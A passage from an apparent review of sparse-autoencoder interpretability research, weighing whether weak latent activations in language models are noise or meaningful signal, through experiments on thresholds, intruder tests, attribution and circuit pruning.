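Here w is a fixed weight linking the latent's direction to that token, and s is the rescaling factor. If s stays the same, doubling the activation doubles its effect on the logit. With w = 0.5 and s = 1, an activation of 8 adds 4 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 55. An activation of 0.4 adds only 0.2 and multiplies the odds by about 1.2.

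The results of an experiment were consistent with this. When the researchers set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and the damage was greater where the latent had been more active. But they compared strong activations only with others about half as large, so the comparison didn't include tokens on which the latent was barely active.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker in deeper models. They think it probably still holds, because these models seem to contain many roughly linear pathways from one layer to the next, but they describe this reasoning as conjecture and heuristics. Continuity guarantees that an activation's effect vanishes as the activation approaches zero, but not that an activation of 0.4 is close enough to zero to ignore. A small extra input can activate a neuron in a later layer if that neuron is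 just below the level at which it switches on, while a large extra input may have little effect on a neuron whose response has already levelled off.

Steering experiments can't settle this either. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent's direction influences behaviour, but the experiment used a value far above any that occurs naturally.

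Even in a one-layer model, the argument applies only when comparing activations of the same latent. An activation of 0.5 with a weight of 4 changes a logit as much as an activation of 4 with a weight of 0.5. A single cutoff for all latents could delete the first but keep the second.

### False positives as a reason to redesign the SAE

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced two SAE architectures, Gated and JumpReLU, that discard weak activations. Both aim to remove the false positives that ReLU lets through, without shrinking genuine activations. *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, illustrates the idea with a toy example of a latent whose pre-activations are high when its feature is present and low otherwise.

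The argument is convincing if real pre-activations look like the picture, with a gap between the "present" and "absent" values where a threshold can go. The Arabic latent has no such clean gap. Its weakest activations include one Arabic-script token for every three others, so a threshold above that range deletes activations on both kinds of token.

Training also does not optimize for such a gap. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active latent, and neither term depends on whether an activation is a false positive. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived a formula for how the average loss changes with a latent's threshold θ. It implies that θ settles where deleting an activation of size θ would increase the squared error by λ on average.

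In the simplest case, the latent's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and its activation is accurate. Deleting an activation of size θ then adds θ² to the squared error, while keeping it adds a penalty of λ, so the learned threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the SAE deletes every activation below 0.5, even if all of them are genuine. An activation below the threshold therefore reduces the error by less than the penalty the developer chose.

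Even so, the new designs worked well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model. At every site, Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs with the same number of active latents, although the ReLU dictionaries were 50% larger. At many sites, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active latents for a similar result. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs consistently beat Gated SAEs at equal sparsity and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. An SAE can evidently do without many small activations if it is trained to.

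There is little evidence that the latents also become easier to interpret, as one might expect if the missing activations were mostly false positives. Human raters judged 342 latents from Gated and ReLU SAEs as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The raters looked especially at each latent's strongest examples, so they could easily have missed an improvement among the weak ones. Human ratings in the later study were similar for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents, but all three designs remove small positive values, so that comparison can't show whether removing them helps.

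Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its directions and corrected only its estimates of activation strength. This recovered a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage, so most of the advantage seems to come from the better directions that the Gated SAE learns during training. A cutoff applied to a finished SAE can't supply those directions. The researchers suggest, however, that pruning the many low activations of ReLU SAEs after training might close some of the gap.

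As a side effect, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. Gated SAEs also have a threshold, so the threshold alone can't explain the difference. But other researchers found far more of these very frequent latents when they tried a more radical way to get rid of weak activations.

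### Forcing every activation to 0 or 1

If weak activations blur a latent's meaning, an SAE whose latents can only be on or off should learn cleaner latents. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. Their binary models select the k largest pre-activations, as TopK does, and then set every selected value to 1. Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders (transcoders with an extra linear path from input to output) on the language model SmolLM2-135M.

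One ordinary TopK latent shows the problem with weak activations. In the top 70% of its activation range, it fired inside Python docstrings. Below that, it fired in a wide variety of texts unrelated to code.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.1 write an explanation for each of 400 latents per model. Llama then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on a highlighted token. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary latents' F1 scores were at least as high as those of ordinary latents in every layer and at every k tested. But replacing the model's own computation with the binary version increased loss more than replacing it with the ordinary version.

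The binary transcoders also contained more latents that fired extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent latent fired on more than half of all tokens and had no discernible meaning, whereas no ordinary latent fired on more than 10%. A plain average hides this problem because it gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that fires once in a thousand tokens. Suppose 99 latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57. When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores this way, the binary latents lost their advantage on SmolLM2-135M and often scored slightly worse than ordinary ones.

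The researchers hypothesize that the information usually stored in weak activations moved into the very frequent latents. They suspect that some ambiguity is unavoidable: "try to remove it, and it gets pushed somewhere else". If they are right, a cutoff imposed during training may improve the latents that people inspect while making others worse.

The experiment doesn't prove this for ordinary cutoffs. Binarisation also removes differences among strong activations, and some of the displaced information may have come from those differences. It also raises an activation that barely made the top k to the same value as the strongest, whereas a cutoff might delete it. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the binary latents still scored higher after weighting, with an F1 score of 0.80 against 0.66. That result comes from a single training run, but it is a reason not to assume the displacement always occurs.

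Binary latents fared better on sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents. After Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of transcoder, the binary ones did better in three of the four layers tested, scoring 67.8 against 60.4 in layer 9. For detecting these concepts, at least, which latents were active seems to have mattered more than how active they were.

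The interpretability scores warrant some caution. One binary latent for words about searching earned a perfect score, but the researchers found several such words on which it didn't fire. The scoring compared active examples with random inactive ones, which rarely contained a word about searching. Like the specificity measurements on Claude 3 Sonnet, it was poor at detecting examples that fit a latent's description but didn't activate it.

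Quirke and colleagues tested whether hard-to-interpret activity is also unimportant. They ranked the latents of a binary transcoder by interpretability score and divided them into groups with roughly equal numbers of activations. They set one group at a time to zero and measured how much the loss increased. Two groups with very high scores mattered more than the rest, but almost all the others had nearly the same effect. If poorly understood activity were mostly noise, zeroing the low-scoring groups should have raised the loss very little. Every activation in this transcoder had the same size, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the importance of small ones. But it weakens the case for assuming that activations contribute little if they don't match a label.

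## The case for keeping weak activations

Weak activations can be useful evidence that a concept is present, and a cutoff discards that evidence along with the errors. Researchers who would keep them can still accept most of the evidence for a cutoff. A latent does become less specific as it fires more weakly, so a single weak activation is poor proof that the concept is present.

### Degree, confidence and combination

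Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept's strength can take any value from zero upwards. If a model represents heat along one direction, "lukewarm tea" should lie a short way along it and "scalding tea" much further. A weak activation on "lukewarm" would then accurately measure a small amount of heat, and a cutoff that removed it would make the text look unrelated to heat.

Strength may instead reflect confidence, as Templeton and colleagues suggested. Suppose that midway through a sentence about a bank, a "finance" latent is active at 1.5 and a "river" latent at 1.2. A cutoff of 1.3 would remove the "river" latent, and an analyst reading the remaining latents would conclude that the model had settled on the financial meaning. If strength measures degree, weak activations should occur where a concept is clearly but mildly present, whereas if it measures confidence, they should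 occur in ambiguous text and grow or vanish as later words resolve the ambiguity.

Several weak activations may also be informative together even if none is informative alone. For example, when Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent is barely active, the probability that the token is Arabic script is only 25%, up from 0.13%. If a second Arabic-script latent is also barely active, is equally informative, and has independent errors, the probability rises to about 99%. That figure is probably too high for real latents, because one unrelated feature can interfere with both and make their errors correlated. Still, an analyst who deletes both values loses whatever evidence they provide together.

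These arguments establish what weak activations could mean. Whether they do mean anything in a trained SAE is an empirical question.

### Finding the odd text out

Ratings against a label, like those on Claude 3 Sonnet, disadvantage weak activations if the label comes from strong examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025) removed the label from the test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

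They trained four TopK SAEs, with k = 32, on different layers of SmolLM2-135M, the small language model that Quirke and colleagues also used. For each latent, they divided the nonzero activations into deciles by strength. In each trial, a rater sees five short texts and has to pick the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four activate it, all within the same decile. The intruder activates other latents. Highlighting marks the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 20%.

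The four texts come from one decile, so the test compares weak examples with other weak examples. They only need to share something a rater can see, and don't have to resemble the strong examples or fit a description of them.

The human raters, Paulo and Belrose themselves, were right 65% of the time on 56 latents, and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, took the same test with more trials for each latent. Its scores were mostly lower than the human scores but ranked the latents similarly (rank correlation 0.85).

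Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher in the top decile than in the bottom one. There was no label, so bad labeling can't explain the gap. Weak examples have less in common with one another than strong ones do. But accuracy in the low deciles stayed well above chance, and above 75% for the most interpretable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that weakly activating examples can carry information about what a latent does.

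The 75% figure shows that some latents have a readable weak range, but Paulo and Belrose grouped the latents by average accuracy over all deciles, so those that did well in the low deciles were more likely to enter the top group. In other groups, accuracy dropped more sharply from strong to weak examples. TopK had also already removed everything outside the 32 largest values on each token, so the lowest decile contains only weak values that TopK kept. The result is evidence against deleting those values, but it doesn't show that the values TopK removed were readable.

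### How much noise could the test hide?

Those who favour a cutoff mainly reply that accuracy can exceed 20% even if most weak activations aren't real. Four examples can share a visible pattern even if many others in the same decile are noise.

A simple model shows how much noise the test would tolerate. Suppose some share of a decile's examples contain the latent's concept and the rest are unrelated texts. If at least two of the examples a rater sees match, the rater notices the pattern and picks at random from the texts that don't fit it. If fewer than two match, the rater guesses among all five texts.

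| Share of activations that are real | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 61% |
| 90% | 82% |

In this model, an accuracy of 31% is clearly above chance even though 60% of the activations behind it are noise. The reply is therefore correct about results that are merely above chance. It is weaker for the most interpretable latents, because an accuracy above 75% would require about 86% of the activations to be real.

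Averages over many latents are harder to interpret. An average of 58% could mean that about three quarters of every latent's weak activations are real, or that half of the latents score 96% while the other half score 20% and show no visible pattern. In the second case, a single cutoff would harm only the high-scoring half.

The model also depends on the assumption that noise has no pattern, which may be false. Suppose a latent for legal contracts also responds weakly to commas because of interference. Its weak examples would all have highlighted commas, and a rater could easily spot an intruder with random words highlighted. The latent would score highly in its low deciles even though those activations had nothing to do with contracts. The intruder test therefore measures whether weak examples resemble one another, not whether they show the latent's main concept.

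*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the test to SAEs for a very different model, Boltz-1, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. The study ran six trials in each decile where a latent had examples. Of 141 latents, 61 beat chance at the 5% significance level. The study applied a stricter standard for calling a latent interpretable, a mean accuracy of at least 50%. But a latent can meet that standard on its strong examples alone. With 90% accuracy in the top five deciles and 20% in the rest, its mean would be 55%. Using the test to choose a cutoff would therefore require the accuracy for each decile separately.

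### Strong texts among weak ones

To test whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates, Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the intruder test in which all five texts activate the same latent, but the intruder comes from a different activation decile than the other four. The language model Llama 3.1 70B judged which text was the intruder.

If a latent stood for a concept that was simply present or absent, its activation strength would carry no further meaning. Texts from different deciles would look alike, and accuracy would be about 20% for every pair of deciles. If strength measured degree, neighbouring deciles would be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier. Accuracy also shouldn't depend on which of the two deciles supplied the odd one out, because a scalding drink stands out among lukewarm ones as much as the reverse.

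The results fit neither pattern. Llama identified the intruder 51% of the time when the other four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When most of the texts were weakly activating, it essentially never beat chance, and its accuracy fell to about 13% when the intruder came from a high decile.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents can't both represent a single concept and be simply on or off. That counts against reducing activations to "active" and "inactive", and against the idea that a cutoff only removes noise from an on/off signal. But they also found no clear evidence that activation strength measures the degree to which a concept is present, although it may for some individual latents.

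The lopsided result might arise because strong texts share a narrow pattern while weak texts are a mixture. A weak text would then stand out among four strong ones. A strong text among four weak ones may instead look like the most typical of the group, so the judge tends to choose one of the others, which would explain an accuracy below chance. The mixture could be noise, but it could also be related ideas at the edge of the concept. The experiment is therefore better evidence that strength matters than it is for any particular account of what a weak activation means.

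### From a shovel to a yellow shovel

The intruder tests cover only activations that remain after the SAE's nonlinearity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) examines values that the nonlinearity removes.

They expected the latents active on "shovel" to remain active in "yellow shovel", with some latents for "yellow" added, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. To test this, they built 200 sequences by inserting nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and putting up to five adjectives in front of each one. They always compared the latents active on the noun itself. The models ranged from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

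Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model, and the first adjective usually caused the largest single change. But when Bolik and colleagues built artificial activation vectors by adding known directions together, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for each direction, so this loss isn't inherent to SAEs.

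The researchers then applied the same SAE to the activation vectors of earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active in earlier layers.

They also inspected the pre-activations of these previously active latents at the layer where each latent was lost. A pre-activation counted as near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's learned JumpReLU threshold, and as negative if it lay below −θ. On the noun, about 80% were near zero and only a few were negative, so adding "yellow" had evidently not pushed most of them strongly negative.

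Thresholding can make a graded change look like the loss of a concept. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.5 might have a pre-activation of 0.6 on "shovel" and 0.4 on "yellow shovel". The pre-activation falls by only a third, but the SAE's output drops from 0.6 to 0. An analyst comparing lists of active latents would see the concept disappear.

The study doesn't show that values just below the cutoff carry usable signal. The near-zero band extends on both sides of zero, so it includes both −0.4 and 0.4. Small positive pre-activations may also be the false positives that JumpReLU was meant to remove. To show that the values are useful, one would have to test whether they distinguish "yellow shovel" from, say, "yellow curtain" better than chance. The 80% applies only to latents that had been active earlier, which make up about half of all lost latents in the middle layers of Gemma 3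 270M.

The pattern also varied between models. Llama 3.1 8B resembled the Gemma models. In Mistral-7B, almost all the previously active lost latents were negative, and GPT-2 Small showed no clear pattern. Some of this variation may come from the SAEs' nonlinearities. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, so a latent with a small positive pre-activation could never count as lost. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, so a lost latent could have a clearly positive pre-activation, which would put it in neither of the two groups.

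### Why might the latents disappear?

Bolik and colleagues weigh several explanations, which differ in how much a cutoff is to blame.

One possible explanation for the lost latents is interference. The directions that "yellow" adds could overlap with the noun's latents and push some of them below their thresholds, even if the model still represents everything about the shovel. To test this, the researchers added random combinations of SAE directions to the noun's activation vector. When they added only positive amounts, the Gemma SAEs lost about as many latents in some layers as they had with real adjectives. But these losses occurred mainly in the early and middle layers, while the losses with real adjectives tended to grow with depth. Interference therefore probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the full pattern.

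Another explanation is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for "garden tool" might not activate when a latent for a particular kind of shovel does. The Gemma SAEs use a training method designed to reduce absorption, but their losses followed broadly the same trends as those of other SAEs.

The lost latents might also be ones that people understand poorly. A language model wrote explanations of lost and surviving latents and used those explanations to predict where each latent would be active. The predictions were less accurate for lost latents, but the difference was small compared with the variation within each group. Bolik and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that some lost latents take part in computations that depend on context or involve many latents at once.

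Finally, the model may have used the information in an earlier layer and no longer use it at the noun. In that case the latent would really have disappeared, and a lower cutoff would recover little of value.

### Do SAEs with more active latents keep more information?

Another experiment by Bolik and colleagues comes closer to measuring useful information. They took words from psychological studies of categories such as birds, measured how many active latents each pair of words shared, and grouped the words by that overlap. They then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

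The Gemma SAEs come in versions with different numbers of active latents. For all five Gemma 3 models and both dictionary sizes, the version with about 60 to 150 active latents scored higher than the version with about 10 to 20. On Gemma 3 4B with the smaller dictionary, the version with more active latents scored 0.466 and the other scored 0.367. The model's initial word vectors, without an SAE, scored 0.438.

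This suggests that a longer list of latents preserves distinctions that a shorter one loses. But it isn't a clean test of a cutoff, because the versions were trained separately and the extra latents in one are not simply the weak activations missing from the other. Overlap is also a coarse measure when each word has only a dozen latents.

The same data include human ratings of how typical each item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and activation strength might capture this kind of difference. The overlap between a category's latents and an item's latents was essentially unrelated to these ratings, but overlap ignores strength, so this doesn't test whether strength tracks typicality. The poor result also can't be attributed to the cutoff, because the model's full activation vectors, which keep all the small values, also matched the ratings only weakly.

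### Mary, John and Martha

A weak activation might be readable without affecting anything the model does, so the case for keeping weak activations would be strongest with an example in which the model's behaviour depends on them.

A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a 2024 post by the researcher Joseph Bloom, described an informal experiment on an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens by choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. In the original model, the head attended to the name "Mary" and not to "John". The commenter replaced the activation vectors with SAE reconstructions that used only the k strongest latents. Three latents were enough for the head to attend to "Mary", but it needed more when "Martha" replaced "John".

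A likely reason is that "Mary" and "Martha" share their strongest latents. Suppose both activate a latent for female first names at 8 and one for people mentioned earlier at 5. Each name also activates its own latent at 0.9. With k = 2, the two reconstructions are identical, so they give the head no basis for selecting one name over the other. With k = 3, they differ only in the third latent, which accounts for just 0.9% of each reconstruction's squared length if the directions are perpendicular. "John" would be easier to separate from either name because its strongest latent would be one for male names.

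This shows how a cutoff could look harmless on average and still remove a distinction that matters for a particular text. The commenter similarly predicted that weakly active latents matter in specific cases "where nuance matters", but called this a weak prediction. The experiment is an anecdote about one head and a few names, and the commenter gives no value of k for "Martha". Ranking latents by strength also doesn't show how weak the extra ones were, since the fourth or fifth strongest latent on a token could still be fairly active.

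Another participant in the discussion reported a result that favours trimming. In a study of one language model circuit, an SAE trained with an L0 of 50 and then cut down to its ten strongest latents per prompt did better on a task-specific measure than an SAE trained with an L0 of 10. It also seemed easier to interpret. But the "Martha" example suggests that the same ten latents might not be enough if the task required a finer distinction.

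## The case for selecting by effect and by use

A small activation can determine what a model does next, as one may have for "Martha", or it can have no effect because no later layer responds to it. Its size doesn't show which is the case. Researchers who hold the third view therefore estimate each activation's effect on a chosen output and keep the activations with the largest effects. When they use a size cutoff, they set it to suit the task.

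### Attribution

The direct way to find an activation's effect is to run the model twice, once normally and once with that activation set to zero, and compare the outputs. The output has to be a single number, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" after "The teachers". In a model with 26 layers and 100 active latents per layer and token, a 50-token prompt has 130,000 activations, so a separate run for each one takes too much compute.

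Attribution estimates all of these effects at once. A single backward pass through the model gives a gradient for each activation, which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. The estimate is then

attribution = activation × gradient

Suppose one latent has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01, while another has an activation of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.9. Their attributions are 0.08 and 0.36. If the output is the difference in log-probabilities above, removing the first latent would lower the odds of "are" against "is" by about 8%, and removing the second would lower them by about 30%. An activation cutoff of 1 keeps the first and deletes the second, which is the wrong choice for anyone studying this output.

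A weak activation can have a large gradient because the gradient measures how much the output changes when the activation changes slightly. That depends on the latent's direction and on how later layers respond to it.

A latent's effect can be estimated relative to zero or to another value, such as its activation on a second prompt. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends zero for SAE latents on the grounds that a latent is nonzero only when it makes part of the activation vector differ from its average. With two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", the score is the gradient times the difference between the latent's two activations. A latent for nouns that fires equally on both prompts then scores zero, even if the model cannot produce a verb without it.

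### Where the estimate goes wrong

A gradient describes the output only near the activation's current value, which can cause a problem called saturation. Suppose the output rises one for one with an activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 8, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, but removing the activation lowers the output by 2.

Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several values between zero and the current activation. With ten evenly spaced values (0, 0.8, 1.6 and so on up to 7.2), the gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the rest. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, close to the true effect of 2. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared the two estimates on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The simple estimate was accurate for most latents but too low in the earliest layers,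 where integrated gradients did much better.

Neither estimate helps when two latents can substitute for each other. Suppose the output is the sum of two activations but can't exceed 1, and both activations are 1.2. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so neither has an individual effect, even when the analyst reruns the model to check. An analyst who deletes every activation without an individual effect would therefore delete both, which lowers the output to 0. Language models do compensate for missing components in this way. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) therefore also tests whether apparently weak components become necessary once their likely substitutes are removed.

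Attribution is useless for some outputs, such as the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after a latent is changed, which one might use to test whether the latent affects the predictions at all. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero. As Elimadi points out, attribution would then give every latent a score of zero, whatever its real effect. Elimadi instead set latents to zero and reran the model.

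Even an accurate attribution measures an activation's effect only on the chosen output. A latent for plural subjects may have a large effect on whether the model writes "are" or "is" and none on whether it can name the capital of France. If an analyst deletes the activations that scored low for verb choice, the remaining ones may not explain how the model names the capital.

### Pruning circuits

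Marks and colleagues used attribution to find circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a behaviour. They treated every latent and every SAE remainder as a node and kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. In one task, the model had to follow phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like" with a verb that agrees with "athlete".

Marks and colleagues tested a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance on the task remained, a share they call faithfulness. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But when they raised the threshold to get a circuit they could label by hand, the 86 remaining nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Selecting by effect can therefore still discard most of a behaviour if the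 threshold is chosen to make the circuit readable.

The SAE remainders also mattered. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, although the remainders made up only 1% to 15% of the variance. A method that ranked only latents would not have detected this effect.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to single prompts. Its attribution graphs show the steps one of Anthropic's models takes to produce a particular token. Most nodes are latents of a cross-layer transcoder, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The strength of the link from one latent to another is the first latent's activation times a weight. The method holds the model's attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, so the links into a latent add up to its pre-activation.

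Because latents can act through other latents, pruning has to count indirect paths. The method converts the absolute strengths of the links into each node to shares that sum to 1. If latent B supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and latent A supplies 50% of the input to B, then A has a 30% influence on the output node through B. The method adds up all such paths and keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence. A similar step removes weak links, keeping enough of the stronger ones to account for 98% of the total.

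This pruning typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of links about 500-fold. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the 100 surviving nodes would have on average 36 times the influence of the 900 deleted ones, but the deleted nodes would together still have a fifth of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

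They also compared effect with size directly by removing each latent in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Influence in the graph predicted the change best, the direct link to the output came second, and activation size came last. The sample is small, but the result supports the third view's main claim.

Fixing the attention patterns, however, leaves out any effect a latent has on where the model attends. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. If a weak activation helped the attention head find "Martha" in the earlier anecdote, this method could prune it.

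### Training an SAE to select by effect

These methods rank activations after training. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) instead changed how the SAE chooses its active latents. They were concerned that ordinary SAEs neglect features with small activations and large effects, since missing such features adds little reconstruction error. When they added random changes to GPT-2's activation vectors, the size of a change was only weakly correlated with its effect on prediction loss. A change's direction could make its effect up to a thousand times larger or smaller.

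Their gradient SAE keeps k latents per token, as TopK does, but ranks them by

score = z + β × z × |gradient|

Here z is the pre-activation, the gradient is of the prediction loss, and β sets how much the estimated effect counts. With the two latents from the earlier example and β = 1, the scores are 8.08 and 0.76, so the large activation ranks higher. The order reverses once β exceeds about 27.

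On one layer of GPT-2 Small, the gradient SAE matched TopK's reconstruction error and increased the loss slightly less at the same sparsity. With 32 active latents per token, 34% of its latents were inactive over a long stretch of data, compared with 43% for TopK. The largest gain was in steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activation vector to influence the output. On average, steering with the gradient SAE's latents raised the probability of their most associated tokens more than five times as much as steering with TopK's latents.

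Performance fell when β was too large, so activation size evidently provided useful information. The small improvement in loss also suggests that TopK's ranking by size discarded little that mattered on average, at least in this layer. The rule has a practical drawback for monitoring because the gradient of the prediction loss depends on the actual next token, so nobody can compute it for the latest token while a model is still writing.

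### Different cutoffs for different jobs

Practice already varies with the task. For labelling, a low cutoff shows the labeller more of a latent's range. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe the procedure in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. A language model reads 15 short passages with a mark on every token where the latent's activation exceeds 1% of its maximum. The model writes a description of the latent, then predicts which of 14 other passages activate it. A passage counts as activating the latent if any token exceeds the same 1% level, so for a latent with a maximum of 30, an activation of 0.31 counts as much as one of 30. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists other approaches, such as drawing examples from all ten activation deciles or using up to 16 random nonzero activations, and notes that these choices significantly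 affect results.

After training, a BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed cutoff instead of the batch rule. Elimadi trained three SAEs on each of two versions of GPT-2 Small. In the main pair, one for each version, the cutoffs were 0.785 and 0.741, so an activation of 0.76 would be active in one SAE and inactive in the other. The cutoffs follow from a target of 32 active latents per token, not from evidence that smaller values are noise.

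A safety classifier has to balance missed cases against false alarms. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, built one from 134 latents of an SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They gave each latent its own cutoff and tried several ways to set it: the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile of its activations, its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, or its maximum. For example, a latent with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would have a cutoff of 1.1 with a multiple of 2.5, and 1.5 with a multiple of 3.5. The best setting depended on the rule for blocking a prompt.

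| Block the prompt if | Best cutoff | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any latent exceeds its cutoff | Mean + 3.5 standard deviations | 93% | 91% |
| Latents exceed their cutoffs at least 8 times in total | Mean + 3 standard deviations | 83% | 41% |
| At least 8 latents exceed their cutoffs on the same token | Mean + 2.5 standard deviations | 79% | 22% |

Even a high cutoff leaves too many false alarms when a single activation can block a prompt. The best cutoff is lower when eight latents have to agree, presumably because requiring agreement filters out isolated errors. This fits the argument that activations that are unreliable alone can be informative together. But Aswal and Hudelot appear to have chosen the settings and measured performance on the same prompts, which would make the figures too favourable. Even the best rule blocked more than a fifth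 of harmless prompts.

Statistical text analysis can work without activation size. Carlson (2025) uses SAEs in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* to find, for example, which concepts become more common in survey answers after people receive some information. A concept counts as present if its latent is active on any token of the answer, however weakly. Carlson ignores size because researchers don't yet understand well what it means.

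Carlson controls errors later, when testing which concepts differ between groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 concepts really differ and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level. Even if the tests find all 100, they will also flag about 495 concepts that don't differ, so about 83% of the findings will be false. Carlson therefore uses stricter tests that limit the number of false findings.

Those tests guard against chance differences between groups, but not against a latent that responds to the wrong thing. Suppose a latent fires by mistake on one token in 1,000. It will appear at least once in about 10% of 100-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers. If one group writes longer answers, the concept will seem more common there. Using a higher cutoff or comparing answers of equal length would reduce this problem.

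### A conclusion that changes with the threshold

The choice of threshold can decide which of two models looks simpler. Elimadi compared an ordinary GPT-2 Small with one trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Both models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between each model's components by attribution and counted how many were needed to reach a given faithfulness. This faithfulness threshold sets how much of the behaviour to recover, and therefore how many weak contributions an analyst can leave out. It is not a cutoff on activation size.

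| Faithfulness target | Connections, ordinary model | Connections, resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model has the smaller circuit at 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the other model's. Elimadi doesn't regard anything below 85% as a faithful circuit. Elimadi found the size advantage at 90% and 95% in all four resistant models that passed the study's checks, and on a second training corpus.

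The eightfold difference also depends on how one defines the required circuit size. Elimadi tested only certain sizes and reported the first that reached each target. The resistant model reached 97% with 2,000 connections, but fell to 92% with 4,000 and was above 95% again at 8,000. If a circuit has to stay above 95% at every larger size tested, the resistant model needs 8,000 connections and the other model needs 16,000, which is only a twofold difference.

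In the same study, Elimadi also counted how many SAE latents accounted for 50%, 80% and 90% of the total attribution on this task. The counts were 48, 193 and 343 in the ordinary model, and 43, 163 and 276 in the resistant model. The resistant model's count was lower each time, so this conclusion doesn't depend on which of the three levels one picks.

### Checking a cutoff

An analyst can check a cutoff before relying on it. The analyst first estimates a null distribution, which is the distribution of the latent's activations when its concept is absent. For a latent that detects Arabic script, this means recording its activations on text that contains no Arabic script. The table gives invented counts per 100,000 tokens.

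| Activation | Text without the concept | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | 700 | 1,000 |

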